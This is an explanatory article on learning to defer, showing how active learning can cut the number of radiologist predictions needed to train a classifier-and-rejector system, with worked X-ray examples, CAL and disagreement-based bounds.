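# Active learning of a human expert's error region: training a deferral system with as few human predictions as possible

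## How a deferral system works and why human predictions are scarce

A deferral system assigns each case to either a machine learning model or a human expert. The model is cheap and quick, the human is sometimes better, and the two often make mistakes on different cases, so dividing the cases well can give better results than either would alone. Training such a system is called learning to defer. The usual training methods need the human's answer on every training case, which can take a great deal of one person's time. Active learning, in which an algorithm selects the cases that someone must answer, offers a way to reduce that time. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) combined the two fields and proved the first results on how few human answers can be enough.

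Their motivating example is a hospital that has trained a model on several thousand chest X-rays, each with a settled diagnosis of pneumonia or no pneumonia. When a new radiologist joins the staff, the hospital would like to send them the images on which the model is weak and the radiologist is strong, but it doesn't yet know which images the radiologist reads well.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested a seemingly simpler alternative to deferral, in which radiologists see the model's predictions and decide every case themselves. The model was more accurate than 78 percent of the 227 professional radiologists in the experiment, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as evidence independent of their own reading, although both came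 from the same image. Unless training can correct these habits, the results favor assigning most cases to either the human alone or the machine alone, as a deferral system does.

### The classifier, the rejector and the deferral loss

The input $x$ is the data the machine receives about a case, here the image. The true label $y$ is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. The classifier $h$ is the machine model, and $h(x)$ is its answer. The expert prediction $m$ is this particular radiologist's answer, which may differ from $y$. The rejector $r$ is a function of $x$ alone that returns 0 if the classifier should answer and 1 if the expert should.

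Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set the problem up in this form. When every mistake costs the same, whoever makes it, the deferral loss is the share of cases that the whole system gets wrong:

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[h(X)\neq Y]\cdot\mathbb{1}[r(X)=0]+\mathbb{1}[M\neq Y]\cdot\mathbb{1}[r(X)=1]\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases. Only one of the two terms can be nonzero for any single case, because $r$ is either 0 or 1. The second term can also include a penalty for the expert's time, but most of the theory does not need it.

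Eight X-rays show how the sum works.

| Case | True label $y$ | Classifier $h(x)$ | Expert $m$ | Rejector $r(x)$ | System's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

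The system errs on cases 5 and 7, so its deferral loss is 2/8, or 0.25. The classifier alone would err on cases 3, 6 and 7 (0.375), and the radiologist alone on cases 2, 5, 7 and 8 (0.5). A radiologist who is correct only half the time still improves the system, provided it defers the right cases to them.

A better rejector could fix one of the two remaining errors. On case 5, the classifier was right but the rejector deferred anyway; leaving the case to the classifier would reduce the loss to 0.125. On case 7, the classifier and the expert were both wrong, so only a different classifier could help. This is the argument for joint learning (training the classifier and rejector together) over staged learning (training the classifier first, without regard to the expert).

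The expert's error region is the set of inputs on which the expert's prediction differs from the true label. In the table, these are cases 2, 5, 7 and 8. The hospital has the true labels on file and can run the classifier as often as it likes, but it has to pay the radiologist for the predictions in the expert column.

Mozannar and Sontag also worked out the best possible rule when nothing restricts the form of $h$ and $r$. The classifier should give the most probable label, and the rejector should defer exactly when

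$$\max_{y}\,P(Y=y\mid X=x)\;\le\;P(M=Y\mid X=x).$$

The left side is the classifier's chance of being right on an image like this one, and the right side is the radiologist's. If the classifier has a 70 percent chance, the system should defer to a radiologist with a 90 percent chance, but use the classifier's prediction if the radiologist has only a 60 percent chance. The hospital can estimate the left side from its files, but it needs the radiologist's predictions to estimate the right side.

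Many real systems defer whenever the model is unsure, without estimating how likely the human is to be right. When David Madras and co-authors introduced learning to defer in 2018, they objected that the human may do just as badly on the images that confuse the model, and that the human's time would be better spent on easier images where the human outperforms the model. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) recounts this objection.

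### What a human prediction costs

A query is a request for the expert's prediction on one chosen case. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues spent an average of 2.79 minutes per patient, and the researchers paid 7.50 to 13 dollars per case to the teleradiology companies that supplied most of them. At those rates, a thousand queries take about 46 hours and cost 7,500 to 13,000 dollars. Readings were quicker in *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, where 111 radiologists working without AI took about 3,279 seconds over 50 images, or a little more than a minute per image.

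Both figures become large when multiplied by the size of a training set. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* that the usual training procedures query every available expert on every training case. CheXpert, the model in the experiment by Agarwal and his co-authors, was trained on X-rays of 65,240 patients. If one radiologist read each of those patients once, at 2.79 minutes per patient, it would take roughly 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, before the hospital could train a rejector in the standard way. The hospital would also have to repeat the process for the next radiologist it hired.

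Records of past human decisions usually can't replace newly collected predictions. Leitão and colleagues use the example of fraud detection, where a model handles most purchases and human analysts review only a small fraction, say 5 percent. The analysts' past decisions cover the cases on which the model was least confident. Those cases are not a random sample, so an estimate of the analysts' abilities based on them may not hold for the purchases they never saw. A hospital that already uses a model to sort its X-rays would have the same gap in its records.

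### Why nobody else's answers will do

Medical datasets often include several doctors' opinions, but these may not be a reliable substitute for the new radiologist's.

A panel's majority vote is too accurate to stand in for a single expert's predictions. Suppose five doctors each err on 20 percent of cases, independently of one another. Their majority vote then errs on about 6 percent. A rejector trained on the panel's votes would treat a single doctor as if they had this lower error rate, and would defer far too often.

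A single colleague with the same overall accuracy is no safer, because the two can make errors on different cases. For example, a second radiologist might also be wrong on half the cases in the table, but on the half that the first gets right (cases 1, 3, 4 and 6). The loss under the table's rejector would then rise from 0.25 to 0.375. The best rejector for this colleague would defer only case 7.

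Radiologists do differ this much in practice. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) estimated that differences in skill can explain 39 percent of the variation in radiologists' pneumonia decisions. They analyzed 4.67 million chest X-rays from emergency rooms run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The radiologists with the highest diagnosis rates also missed the most cases, according to a summary from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. If radiologists differed mainly in how much evidence they needed to diagnose pneumonia, those with the highest diagnosis rates should have missed the fewest. A hospital therefore cannot correct for a new radiologist by adjusting for that threshold alone.

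### What the expert knows and the machine does not

The radiologist may also see more than $x$. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this by giving the expert a separate domain of information, and Charusaie and colleagues give the example of a patient's medical records, which privacy rules may keep from the machine. A cloudy patch on an X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough in the notes makes pneumonia the more likely explanation, while the absence of one makes cancer more likely than before. Agarwal and colleagues measured the value of such notes by giving them to radiologists in some rounds and not in others. The clinical history, which the model never had, reduced the gap between the radiologists' stated probabilities and the reference diagnosis by a modest 4.0 percent.

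Side information is one reason to keep a human in the system, but it also makes the human harder to predict. Two patients can have nearly identical images but different notes, and the radiologist may be right about one and wrong about the other. Given only the image, the expert's error then looks partly random, and $P(M=Y\mid X=x)$ is strictly between 0 and 1, whereas much of the theory assumes it is either 0 or 1.

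An expert's error region always depends on how the true label is defined. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues averaged the judgments of five specialists to get a reference diagnosis. When they built the reference in other ways, the yes-or-no labels agreed with the original ones in at least 88.9 percent of cases. That agreement is good, but up to about one label in nine could still change with the method, and each change would turn a correct expert prediction into an error or the reverse.

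### How the problem differs from ordinary active learning

In ordinary active learning, the labels are scarce. *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2014) gives the example of sorting web pages into news and other material. A program can collect millions of pages very quickly, but a person has to read each one to classify it. The person's answer is the label, and the aim is a classifier that would agree with that person.

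The hospital is in almost the opposite position, since it has the labels and buys the expert's predictions. Although DeSalvo and colleagues borrow heavily from active learning in their methods, they call their setting "fundamentally different" for this reason. The same asymmetry appears in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), which studies systems that learn while in use. In one version of the problem, the system sees the true outcome after every case but sees the expert's answer only if it pays for it.

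The hospital can therefore train a classifier and measure where it fails before querying the radiologist. When it does query the radiologist, it can compare the answer with the label on file, and the answer affects the deferral loss only through whether the two match. So even if the diagnosis had twenty categories, the hospital would only need to learn a yes-or-no function of the image, namely whether this radiologist will get it wrong. A learned function that predicts this is called an error model. The radiologist's mistakes are what the hospital wants to learn about, whereas in ordinary active learning they would be noise in the data.

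### Version spaces and disagreement

The theory of which cases to query comes from ordinary active learning and is easiest to learn there. In a simple example, each image has a cloudiness score between 0 and 1, and its label is 1 whenever the score exceeds an unknown cut-off. The candidate models are all the possible cut-offs.

A problem is realizable if some model in the chosen class makes no errors. This problem is realizable because, by construction, one of the cut-offs is always correct. It would not be realizable if cloudiness predicted the label only most of the time, because every cut-off would then make some errors.

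Suppose an image with score 0.40 has label 0 and an image with score 0.85 has label 1. The cut-off must then lie between 0.40 and 0.85. The models that remain consistent with everything observed so far form the version space. All of them give the same answer on an image with score 0.20, and all of them give the same answer on one with score 0.95. They differ only on images whose scores fall between 0.40 and 0.85, and those images make up the disagreement region. In symbols, following Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, with $F$ for the class of models and $S$ for the labelled cases so far,

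$$V=\{f\in F: f(x)=y \text{ for every } (x,y)\in S\},\qquad \mathrm{DIS}(V)=\{x: f(x)\neq g(x)\text{ for some } f,g\in V\}.$$

How many labels a learner needs depends partly on how flexible the class is, since a more flexible class takes more data to learn. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points for which the class can produce every possible pattern of labels. Cut-offs have VC dimension 1, because a cut-off can label a single image 0 or 1, but no cut-off can label the clearer of two images 1 and the cloudier one 0. Straight lines dividing a plane have VC dimension 3, and upright rectangles have 4.

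Flexibility does not settle how much there is to gain from choosing the cases. That depends on how fast the disagreement region shrinks as the surviving models get better, and the disagreement coefficient measures it. Let $f^*$ be the correct model, and let $B(f^*,t)$ be the set of models that differ from it on at most a share $t$ of cases. Then

$$\theta=\sup_{t>t_0}\frac{P\big(\mathrm{DIS}(B(f^*,t))\big)}{t},$$

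where $t_0$ is the smallest error rate of interest, and by convention $\theta$ is never less than 1. In words: take all the models that are nearly right, see on what share of cases at least two of them differ, and divide by how wrong they may be. For cut-offs with evenly spread scores, the models within $t$ of the correct one have cut-offs at most $t$ to either side. They disagree on a strip of width $2t$, so $\theta=2$.

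Small values like this favour active learning, but they are not guaranteed. For flat boundaries through the centre of a sphere in $k$ dimensions, with cases spread evenly over its surface, Wiener and colleagues cite a result that puts $\theta$ within a factor of four of $\pi\sqrt{k}$ or $1/t_0$, whichever is smaller, so it grows with the number of features. Hanneke describes a much worse case, in which the label is 1 inside an unknown rectangle and 0 outside, and the true rectangle is so small that no case ever falls in it. Every observed label is then 0. For any new point, a tiny rectangle around that point alone is still consistent with all the data, so the disagreement region remains practically the whole space however many labels one collects. The ratio in the definition is $1/t$, which has no upper limit as $t$ goes to zero.

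### The CAL algorithm

The basic algorithm for realizable problems is called CAL, after David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner, who published it in 1994. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives its principle as "never request a label that can be deduced from information already obtained."

1. Start with a version space that contains every model in the class.
2. Draw the next case at random.
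3. If all models in the version space give the same answer on it, buy nothing and return to step 2.
4. If at least two models differ on it, buy the label and discard every model that gave the other answer. Return to step 2.
5. Stop when the label budget is spent, and keep any model that remains.

This example applies the method to the cloudiness problem, with the correct cut-off at 0.62. The first image scores 0.40, and the learner requests its label, which is 0. The next scores 0.85, and the learner requests its label too, which is 1. An image that scores 0.20 needs no request, since every cut-off consistent with the labels so far puts it at 0. Scores of 0.70 and 0.55 fall in the disagreement region, so the learner requests both labels, which narrow the cut-off to between 0.55 and 0.70. A score of 0.91 needs no request. A score of 0.60 does, and its label narrows the cut-off to between 0.60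 and 0.70. The learner has now requested five labels for seven images, and from here on about nine images in ten will need no request.

In a realizable problem, skipping cases on which all surviving models agree loses no information. The correct model agrees with every label, so it never leaves the version space, and any answer shared by all the models there must be right. Wiener and colleagues note that the version space is therefore always the same as if the learner had requested every label.

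The test in step 3 works even when the class has too many models to list. The learner searches for a model that fits all the data so far and predicts 0 on the new case, then for another that fits and predicts 1. It requests the label only if both exist. This search is trivial for cut-offs but hard to do exactly for neural networks, though researchers are studying approximate and modified versions. For example, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) includes an algorithm called NeuralCAL that still queries only inside the disagreement region, and whose analysis uses a disagreement coefficient.

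The saving is easiest to see when the learner works in rounds, each time requesting a batch of labels from the current disagreement region, which holds a share $p$ of all cases. A batch whose size is roughly proportional to $\theta$ times the VC dimension is enough, with high probability, to eliminate every model that errs on more than a fraction $1/(2\theta)$ of the region. The remaining models make no errors outside the region, so each is wrong on at most $p/(2\theta)$ of all cases. By the definition of $\theta$, models that close to the correct one can disagree on at most $\theta\cdot p/(2\theta)=p/2$ of cases, so the region at least halves. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) states that this halving happens every round and that the dependence of the number of labels on the target error improves exponentially, as long as the disagreement coefficient is finite.

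Seven halvings shrink the region to below 1 percent of cases, and ten shrink it to below 0.1 percent. A learner that requests labels for random cases needs a number of labels that grows at least in proportion to one over the target error, so lowering the target from 1 percent to 0.1 percent requires ten times as many.

All of this assumes realizability. Step 4 discards a model for a single mismatch, so if labels are even occasionally inconsistent, one bad answer can permanently eliminate the best model. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) explains that versions built for noisy data must weigh evidence over many labels before they eliminate anything, so they shrink the region more slowly. A radiologist who also reads the patient's notes is a noisy source in this sense, because their predictions can depend on information that isn't in the image.

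### The order of the work

CAL queries labels, but the hospital wants to query the radiologist's predictions, so it must decide whether the version space contains possible rejectors or possible error models of the radiologist. The choice depends on how the hospital will use the predictions, which it should decide before making any queries. If the classifier is already in use and will not change, the radiologist's accuracy matters mainly on images where the classifier is likely to fail. If the hospital is willing to retrain the classifier around the radiologist's weaknesses, it needs to know the radiologist's error region across all images.

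Next, the hospital chooses which images to ask the radiologist about. It uses the answers to fit the classifier and rejector, normally by minimising a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the deferral loss that a computer can optimise. It then has to check the result, and the queried cases are a poor basis for this because an algorithm like CAL picks cases where its models were uncertain. The hospital should therefore set aside part of the radiologist's time for images drawn at random.

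## What a random sample of the expert's predictions buys

The simplest way to learn about the new radiologist is to have them read X-rays drawn at random. A method that chooses the images is worth using only if it needs fewer readings than random sampling does. The number of random readings needed depends partly on whether the hospital uses them to train only the rejector or the classifier as well.

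### Training the classifier with or without the expert

Let $H$ be the class of classifiers the hospital is willing to consider and $R$ the class of rejectors. Staged learning first picks the classifier with the fewest errors over all cases and then, with that classifier fixed, the rejector with the lowest deferral loss:

$$\hat h=\arg\min_{h\in H}P(h(X)\neq Y),\qquad \hat r=\arg\min_{r\in R}L(\hat h,r).$$

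Only the second step uses the radiologist's predictions. Joint learning searches both classes at once for the pair $(h^*,r^*)$ that minimises $L(h,r)$, so it also needs those predictions to train the classifier.

If $H$ contained every possible function, the two methods would produce equally good systems, because the best classifier would be the same with or without a radiologist. Real classes are more limited, so the classifier has to make some errors, and joint learning can choose one whose errors fall on images that the radiologist reads well.

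Suppose the machine's only input is two numbers, the cloudiness of the left lung and of the right. In this example, pneumonia clouds exactly one lung and heart failure clouds both. The classifier and the rejector must each divide the plane with a straight line. A line can correctly label any three of the four types of image (neither lung cloudy, only the left, only the right, or both), but not all four.

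| Clouded lung | Share of cases | True label | Radiologist | Staged classifier | Joint classifier | Joint rejector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left only | 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right only | 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 24% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The staged classifier errs on images with both lungs clouded, because they are the rarest type. The radiologist misreads the same images, so no rejector can help, and the deferral loss is 0.24. The joint classifier errs on images with only the left lung clouded. Without deferral, its error would be 0.25, slightly higher than the staged classifier's. But the rejector sends exactly those images to the radiologist, who reads them correctly, so the deferral loss is 0.

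Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 random problems of this general kind. Each had two groups of cases, an expert who used the best possible boundary for one of the groups, and a machine limited to flat boundaries. They used a common practical version of staged learning, in which a second model estimates the chance that the expert is right and the system defers when that estimate exceeds the classifier's confidence. Joint learning was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate (95 percent interval 3.71 to 9.06). It also matched a system that was given the group of each training case.

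That advantage depended on giving the classifier no credit during training for fitting cases that the expert already answered correctly. When Mozannar and Sontag gave it full or half credit for those cases, joint learning did no better than staged learning, because a linear boundary couldn't both fit them and adapt to the expert.

### How large the gap can be

Charusaie and colleagues asked how much staged learning can lose in the worst case. They assumed unlimited data, so the loss they measured comes entirely from training the classifier first. Write $d(H)$ and $d(R)$ for the VC dimensions of the two classes. The quantity they studied is

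$$\Delta=\inf_{H,R}\ \sup_{P}\ \big[L(\hat h,\hat r)-L(h^*,r^*)\big].$$

The supremum picks the most damaging combination of cases, labels and expert. The infimum then picks, among all pairs of classes with the given VC dimensions, the pair that suffers least from it. Their Theorem 1 states that

$$\frac{1}{d(H)+1}\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;\frac{d(R)}{d(H)}.$$

The proof of the lower bound generalises the table above. It uses $d(H)+1$ cases of almost equal probability, labelled so that a classifier in $H$ can fit any $d(H)$ of them but not all. The expert is wrong on the least probable case. Staged learning produces a classifier that is also wrong on that case, while joint learning moves the classifier's error to a case that the expert gets right. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3, so the bound is 1/4. The gap of 0.24 in the table approaches this bound as the four shares become equal.

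The argument works only if some rejector can defer one of these cases and keep the other. This is a mild requirement, but VC dimension alone does not guarantee it. If the rejectors could defer only images on which all the classifiers agree, staged and joint learning would always perform equally well. The lower bound is therefore a little less general than the theorem, which is stated for every pair of classes.

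A more serious limitation of the upper bound is that Charusaie and colleagues prove it only for one specially chosen pair of classes. In this pair, each classifier answers 1 on at most $d(H)$ individual images and 0 on all others, and each rejector defers at most $d(R)$ individual images. Staged learning can therefore waste at most $d(R)$ of the classifier's 1s on images that the expert would have handled. The resulting gap is no greater than the value of the $d(R)$ least useful 1s, which is at most $d(R)/d(H)$. The proof does not guarantee a gap this small for the linear models or neural networks that a hospital might use.

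With $d(H)=50$ and $d(R)=5$, the bounds put $\Delta$ between about 0.02 and 0.10. Raising $d(R)$ to 50 makes the upper bound 1, which is uninformative because a deferral loss cannot exceed 1. The upper bound is also uninformative whenever the rejector class is at least as rich as the classifier class, as is often the case when both are neural networks of similar size.

Both bounds also concern the worst case. The radiologist in the table misreads exactly the images that the staged classifier gets wrong. If the radiologist had read those images correctly, staged learning would have lost nothing.

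The theorem leaves the question open for a large neural network, because the lower bound is close to zero and the upper bound does not apply. Charusaie and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their simulated expert was always right on five of the classes and guessed at random on the rest. They trained classifiers of eight sizes, with between one and a hundred channels in each of two image-filtering layers, and repeated the training ten times. The advantage of joint learning shrank as the classifier grew.

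This agrees with the direction of the lower bound, although parameter counts only roughly approximate VC dimension. It isn't evidence for the upper bound, because the rejector was always as large as the largest classifier and so, by the same rough measure, $d(R)/d(H)$ never fell below 1. The networks were deliberately simple, because a stronger architecture can classify nearly every CIFAR-10 image correctly and leave little gap to measure.

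A system with a richer classifier must still defer to the radiologist on cases that only the radiologist's side information can settle. The classifier itself, however, may not need human data for its training.

### When expert predictions are few

We have assumed unlimited data so far, but the hospital has a large set of $n_u$ images with true labels and a small set of $n_l$ images with both true labels and the radiologist's predictions. Staged learning can train the classifier on the large set and use the small set only for the rejector. Plain joint learning has to train both the classifier and the rejector on the small set.

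Proposition 1 of Charusaie and colleagues compares the resulting guarantees. Each one limits how far the trained system's deferral loss can exceed the best achievable, and each is a sum of terms for the complexity of the classifier class, the complexity of the rejector class, and chance. The terms for the rejector depend on $n_l$ under both methods. The term for the classifier depends on $n_u$ under staged learning and on $n_l$ under joint learning. For a class of VC dimension $d$ and a sample of $n$ cases, that term is at most

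$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(en/d)}{n}}.$$

With a classifier class of $d=50$, 500 expert predictions and 50,000 labelled images, $\ln(en/d)$ for joint learning is about 3.30 and the term is $\sqrt{100\times3.30/500}$, or about 0.81. For staged learning, the logarithm is about 7.91 and the term is $\sqrt{100\times7.91/50{,}000}$, or about 0.13. To bring joint learning's term down to 0.13, the radiologist would have to read all 50,000 images. At 2.79 minutes each, this would take about 2,300 hours, compared with 23 hours for 500 images.

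These figures are useful for comparing the methods but are poor forecasts, because real systems usually do far better than such bounds. At 500 predictions, a rejector class with $d=5$ adds about 0.67 to both guarantees, bringing them to roughly 0.8 for staged learning and 1.5 for joint learning before the smaller terms. Since the deferral loss can't exceed 1, the guarantee for joint learning is vacuous and the one for staged learning is very weak.

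The proposition also assumes that $H$ contains the best of all classifiers that use only the image. Charusaie and colleagues call this realizability, though the term usually means the stronger condition that some classifier in $H$ has zero error. Under the weaker assumption, training the classifier alone does not make the system worse in the long run, so the gap in Theorem 1 disappears. The straight lines in the table violate this assumption.

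When the assumption fails, staged learning leaves a gap that more labels will not remove, whereas joint learning keeps improving as the radiologist reads more images. As a rough comparison, if the gap is 1/51, the theorem's lower bound for $d(H)=50$, joint learning needs about 36,000 expert predictions before its classifier term falls to the level of staged learning's term plus the gap. If the gap is 0.2, it needs around 5,500.

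In their second CIFAR-10 experiment, Charusaie and colleagues varied the share of training images that had expert predictions, again with ten repeats. Staged learning trained its classifier on all the images, while joint learning used only those with expert predictions. Staged learning was more accurate when most images lacked an expert prediction, which is consistent with Proposition 1. The researchers also tried a compromise, first training the joint model on all the true labels and then using the images with expert predictions to teach it when to defer. This improved on plain joint learning but was still less accurate than staged learning when expert predictions were scarce.

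A small training set does not by itself favour staged learning. When Mozannar and Sontag trained on only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, all with predictions from a similar simulated expert, joint learning reached 70.12 percent accuracy and staged learning reached 62.33 percent. Staged learning had no additional labels to use and had to fit two networks instead of one. With the full training set and an expert prediction for every image, joint learning's advantage averaged only about one percentage point across experts of varying skill.

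### Filling in the missing predictions

Joint learning can also use the images that the expert never saw. Mozannar and Sontag trained an error model on the images with expert predictions, used it to predict whether the expert would err on each of the others, and then trained the classifier and rejector jointly on all the images.

They tested this on CIFAR10H, a dataset with about fifty crowdworkers' answers for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each image they drew one answer at random to simulate an average annotator, whose accuracy was 95.22 percent. They trained on 5,000 images with these answers and 50,000 with true labels only, and tested on the other 5,000 CIFAR10H images. The results below are averages over ten random splits.

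| Training method | System accuracy | Share the classifier kept | Classifier accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.09% |
| Joint, true labels first, then expert data | 96.03% | 60.81% | 98.11% |
| Joint, with filled-in predictions | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.2% |

The staged system was about as accurate as the annotator alone, and it deferred only about 21 percent of cases. Filling in the predictions raised accuracy by 1.2 points but increased the share of deferred cases to about 48 percent. A hospital short of radiologists might prefer the staged system. The annotator was a composite of many people, so the experiment doesn't show how well an error model can learn one person's habits from 5,000 answers.

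If a good error model can supply the missing predictions, the hospital can adapt the classifier to the radiologist without having the radiologist read tens of thousands of images. The number of queries then depends on how hard the error region is to learn. The complexity of the classifier class affects only how many true labels are needed, and those are easy to get.

These bounds leave out a practical risk of joint training. They assume that the computer minimises the deferral loss itself, but in practice it minimises a surrogate loss. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) describes how adding a fixed penalty for each consultation, a natural way to account for the radiologist's time, can make common joint methods underfit the classifier. The penalty flattens the classifier's learned probabilities, and the effect grows with the number of classes. Researchers have proposed several corrections, including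 treating the classifier and experts separately, as in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026).

A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't retrain it, so it can only train the rule for when to defer. Recent papers call this the two-stage setting, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) treats it as one of the two main branches of the field. *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) extends it to systems that must predict both categories and quantities. A hospital that can retrain its classifier has most to gain from doing so when the classifier is small or weak and the radiologist is reliable on a recognisable group of images.

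### The number of predictions to beat

Charusaie and colleagues give the same order of growth for staged and joint learning from random samples. To guarantee a deferral loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable, either method needs on the order of

$$\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

expert predictions. The $\varepsilon^2$ comes from the square root in the complexity term, since halving the term takes at least four times as many cases. The next table shows how many random cases bring that one term down to a given size.

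| Size of the complexity term | VC dimension 5 | VC dimension 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8,400 | 84,000 |
| 0.05 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.35 million | 13.5 million |

Under staged learning, the number of cases the radiologist must read depends on the complexity of the rejector class but not on that of the classifier class. If the rejector class has VC dimension 5 and the classifier class has VC dimension 50, the first column of the table gives the number of readings needed. Even these numbers are far more than one person could read.

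Random sampling looks much better if the problem is realizable. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 candidate error models and knows that one of them predicts the radiologist's errors perfectly. It can discard any candidate at the first mismatch. A candidate that is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of cases survives $n$ random readings with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. To eliminate all such candidates with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough that

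$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(1000/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$ this is about 990 readings, or 46 hours of the radiologist's time. If we don't assume that one candidate is perfect, the standard guarantee for the same 1,000 candidates requires $n\ge 2\ln(2000/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, or about 212,000 readings, to come within 0.01 of the best candidate.

Charusaie and colleagues compare the $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ of random sampling with a figure on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for DoD, their active learning algorithm, and they acknowledge that the second figure assumes realizability. Much of the difference comes from that assumption, which would also reduce the number of predictions a random sample needs. In the example with 1,000 candidates, a selection rule that relies on a perfect error model should therefore be compared with a random sample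 of 990 readings, not 212,000.

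## Querying where possible rejectors disagree

For their first selection rule, Charusaie and colleagues assume that some pair of a classifier and a rejector in the chosen classes, $(h^*,r^*)$, has a deferral loss of zero. This means the classifier is right on every image the system keeps, and the radiologist is right on every image it defers. To find such a pair with few queries, they adapt CAL, which requests a label only when the surviving models disagree on it. The candidates are now pairs of a classifier and a rejector instead of single models.

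### Where two systems can differ

CAL can compute its disagreement region without making any new queries, because each model's answer depends only on the image. A deferral system's answer can also depend on the radiologist. Suppose one candidate system keeps an image and correctly answers 1, while another defers it. The two systems differ if the radiologist answers 0 and agree if the radiologist answers 1. The hospital can find out which only by querying the radiologist.

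The true labels on file help. Before making any queries, the hospital can discard every pair whose classifier errs on an image that its rejector would keep. The remaining pairs form the starting version space:

$$V_0=\{(h,r)\in H\times R:\ h(x)=y\ \text{for every } x \text{ with } r(x)=0\}.$$

Take any two of these pairs and any image. If both keep the image, both give the true label. If both defer it, both give the radiologist's answer, whatever that is. Their answers can differ only if one pair keeps the image and the other defers it, and then they differ exactly when the radiologist is wrong. The rule therefore draws its queries at random from the images on which surviving rejectors differ:

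$$\mathrm{DIS}(V)=\{x:\ r_1(x)\neq r_2(x)\ \text{for some } (h_1,r_1),(h_2,r_2)\in V\}.$$

This region includes every image on which two surviving systems give different answers. It also includes images on which they all give the same answer because the radiologist is right, and these images are the rule's weakness.

Computing $V_0$ exactly requires the true label of every image that could occur. Charusaie and colleagues note that a random sample of labelled images is enough to check the classifiers to within an error of $\varepsilon$, if its size is on the order of $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\big(d(H)\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\big)$. For $d(H)=50$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 23,000 images, up to a constant factor.

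### What each answer rules out

Let $S_j$ be the batch of images queried in round $j$, with their true labels and the radiologist's predictions. The update keeps only the pairs that would not have deferred an image the radiologist got wrong:

$$V_j=\{(h,r)\in V_{j-1}:\ m=y\ \text{for every } (x,y,m)\in S_j \text{ with } r(x)=1\}.$$

A wrong prediction by the expert removes every pair that defers that image, but a correct one removes nothing, because the pairs that defer the image and the pairs that keep it all get it right. In CAL, by contrast, the surviving models disagree on every queried case, so either answer eliminates at least one of them.

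A small example has eight equally common types of image, numbered from clearest to cloudiest, two possible classifiers, A and B, and nine possible rejectors. Rejector $r_c$ defers type $c$ and everything cloudier, so $r_1$ defers all eight types and $r_9$ defers none. The hospital can fill in the two classifier columns below from its files, but not the last column.

| Image | Classifier A | Classifier B | Radiologist |
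|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | wrong |
| 4 | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | right | right | right |
| 6 | right | right | wrong |
| 7 | wrong | right | right |
| 8 | right | right | right |

Classifier A errs on image 7, so its rejector must defer that image, which leaves $r_1$ to $r_7$. Classifier B errs on image 4, which leaves $r_1$ to $r_4$. The starting version space therefore has 11 of the 18 possible pairs. All 11 defer images 7 and 8, but they differ on images 1 to 6.

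In the first round, the hospital draws two images from that region, say 3 and 5. The radiologist is wrong on image 3, which removes the six pairs that use $r_1$, $r_2$ or $r_3$, and right on image 5, which removes none. The remaining pairs are A with $r_4$, $r_5$, $r_6$ or $r_7$, and B with $r_4$. Their rejectors differ only on images 4, 5 and 6.

In the second round, the hospital draws images 4 and 6. The radiologist is right on 4, which again removes no pairs, and wrong on 6, which removes every pair except A with $r_7$. The disagreement region is now empty, so the algorithm stops after four queries.

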